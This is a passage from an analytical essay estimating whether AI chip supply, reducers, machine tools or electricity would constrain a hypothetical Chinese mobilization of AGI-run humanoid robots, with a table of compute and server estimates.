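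### Would chips run out before factories?

China could run short of chips even before a mobilization began, because it needs them to develop AGI. In *AI 2027*, China has only about 10% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, while American companies have 70%. Its leading AI project moves at half the speed of its American rival, mainly because it has less computing power. It stays close partly by stealing an American model, which is a risky assumption for a forecast.

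Once China had AGI, it would need relatively few chips to plan a mobilization. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes about a quadrillion calculations per second. A current server with eight AI chips provides about 30 times that. Because it can run around the clock, it could replace about 130 people who work normal hours. Ten thousand servers could do the work of 1.3 million engineers and planners, which is probably more than enough to design every factory China could build.

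Robots could need far more computing power, especially if they worked around the clock. The brain estimate is extremely uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 100 petaflops. The table shows how many servers China would need for 500,000 humanoids, the most that today's reducer supply allows in a year, and for 12 million, a year's output at a million a month.

| Computing power per robot (petaflops per second) | Servers for 500,000 robots | Servers for 12 million robots |
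|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 170 | 4,000 |
| 1 | about 17,000 | 400,000 |
| 100 | about 1.7 million | 40 million |

China's own supply of AI chips is hard to estimate. A reader of Dean's story estimated that the world produced the equivalent of about three million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, in 2025. If China got a tenth of that, it received the equivalent of roughly 20,000 of these servers that year. By the middle estimate, they could just about run 500,000 robots if China used the chips for nothing else. They could run only one-twentieth of the 12 million robots.

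Reducers and machine tools would therefore probably limit China in the first year or so, and chips would become the tighter limit as the number of robots grew. At the top of the range, chips would run out almost immediately, while at the bottom China could run 12 million robots on a fifth of one year's supply. Existing robots do useful work with far less computing power than a brain is thought to need, which makes the lower estimates more plausible for simple factory jobs. Binder also notes that AI of a given ability needs much less computing power each year, so China could run more robots on the same chips.

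In Dean's story, China escapes the shortage by using robots to build chip factories. Robots could put up the buildings and do much of the work inside, but they would not replace missing lithography machines. AGI might considerably speed up research on these machines, but Chinese firms would still have to make the parts and show that they last.

China's lead in electricity would only partly make up for having fewer chips. Another reader of Dean's story calculated that a one-kilowatt chip costs about $20,000, while enough solar panels and batteries to run it almost continuously in Texas cost about $4,100. An American company that can afford the chip can therefore usually afford the power. A second reader agreed with the arithmetic but pointed out that American rules often stop people from building energy projects where they are needed. China would gain most from its extra power if the United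 States had plenty of chips but could not get permission to build the power supply for them.
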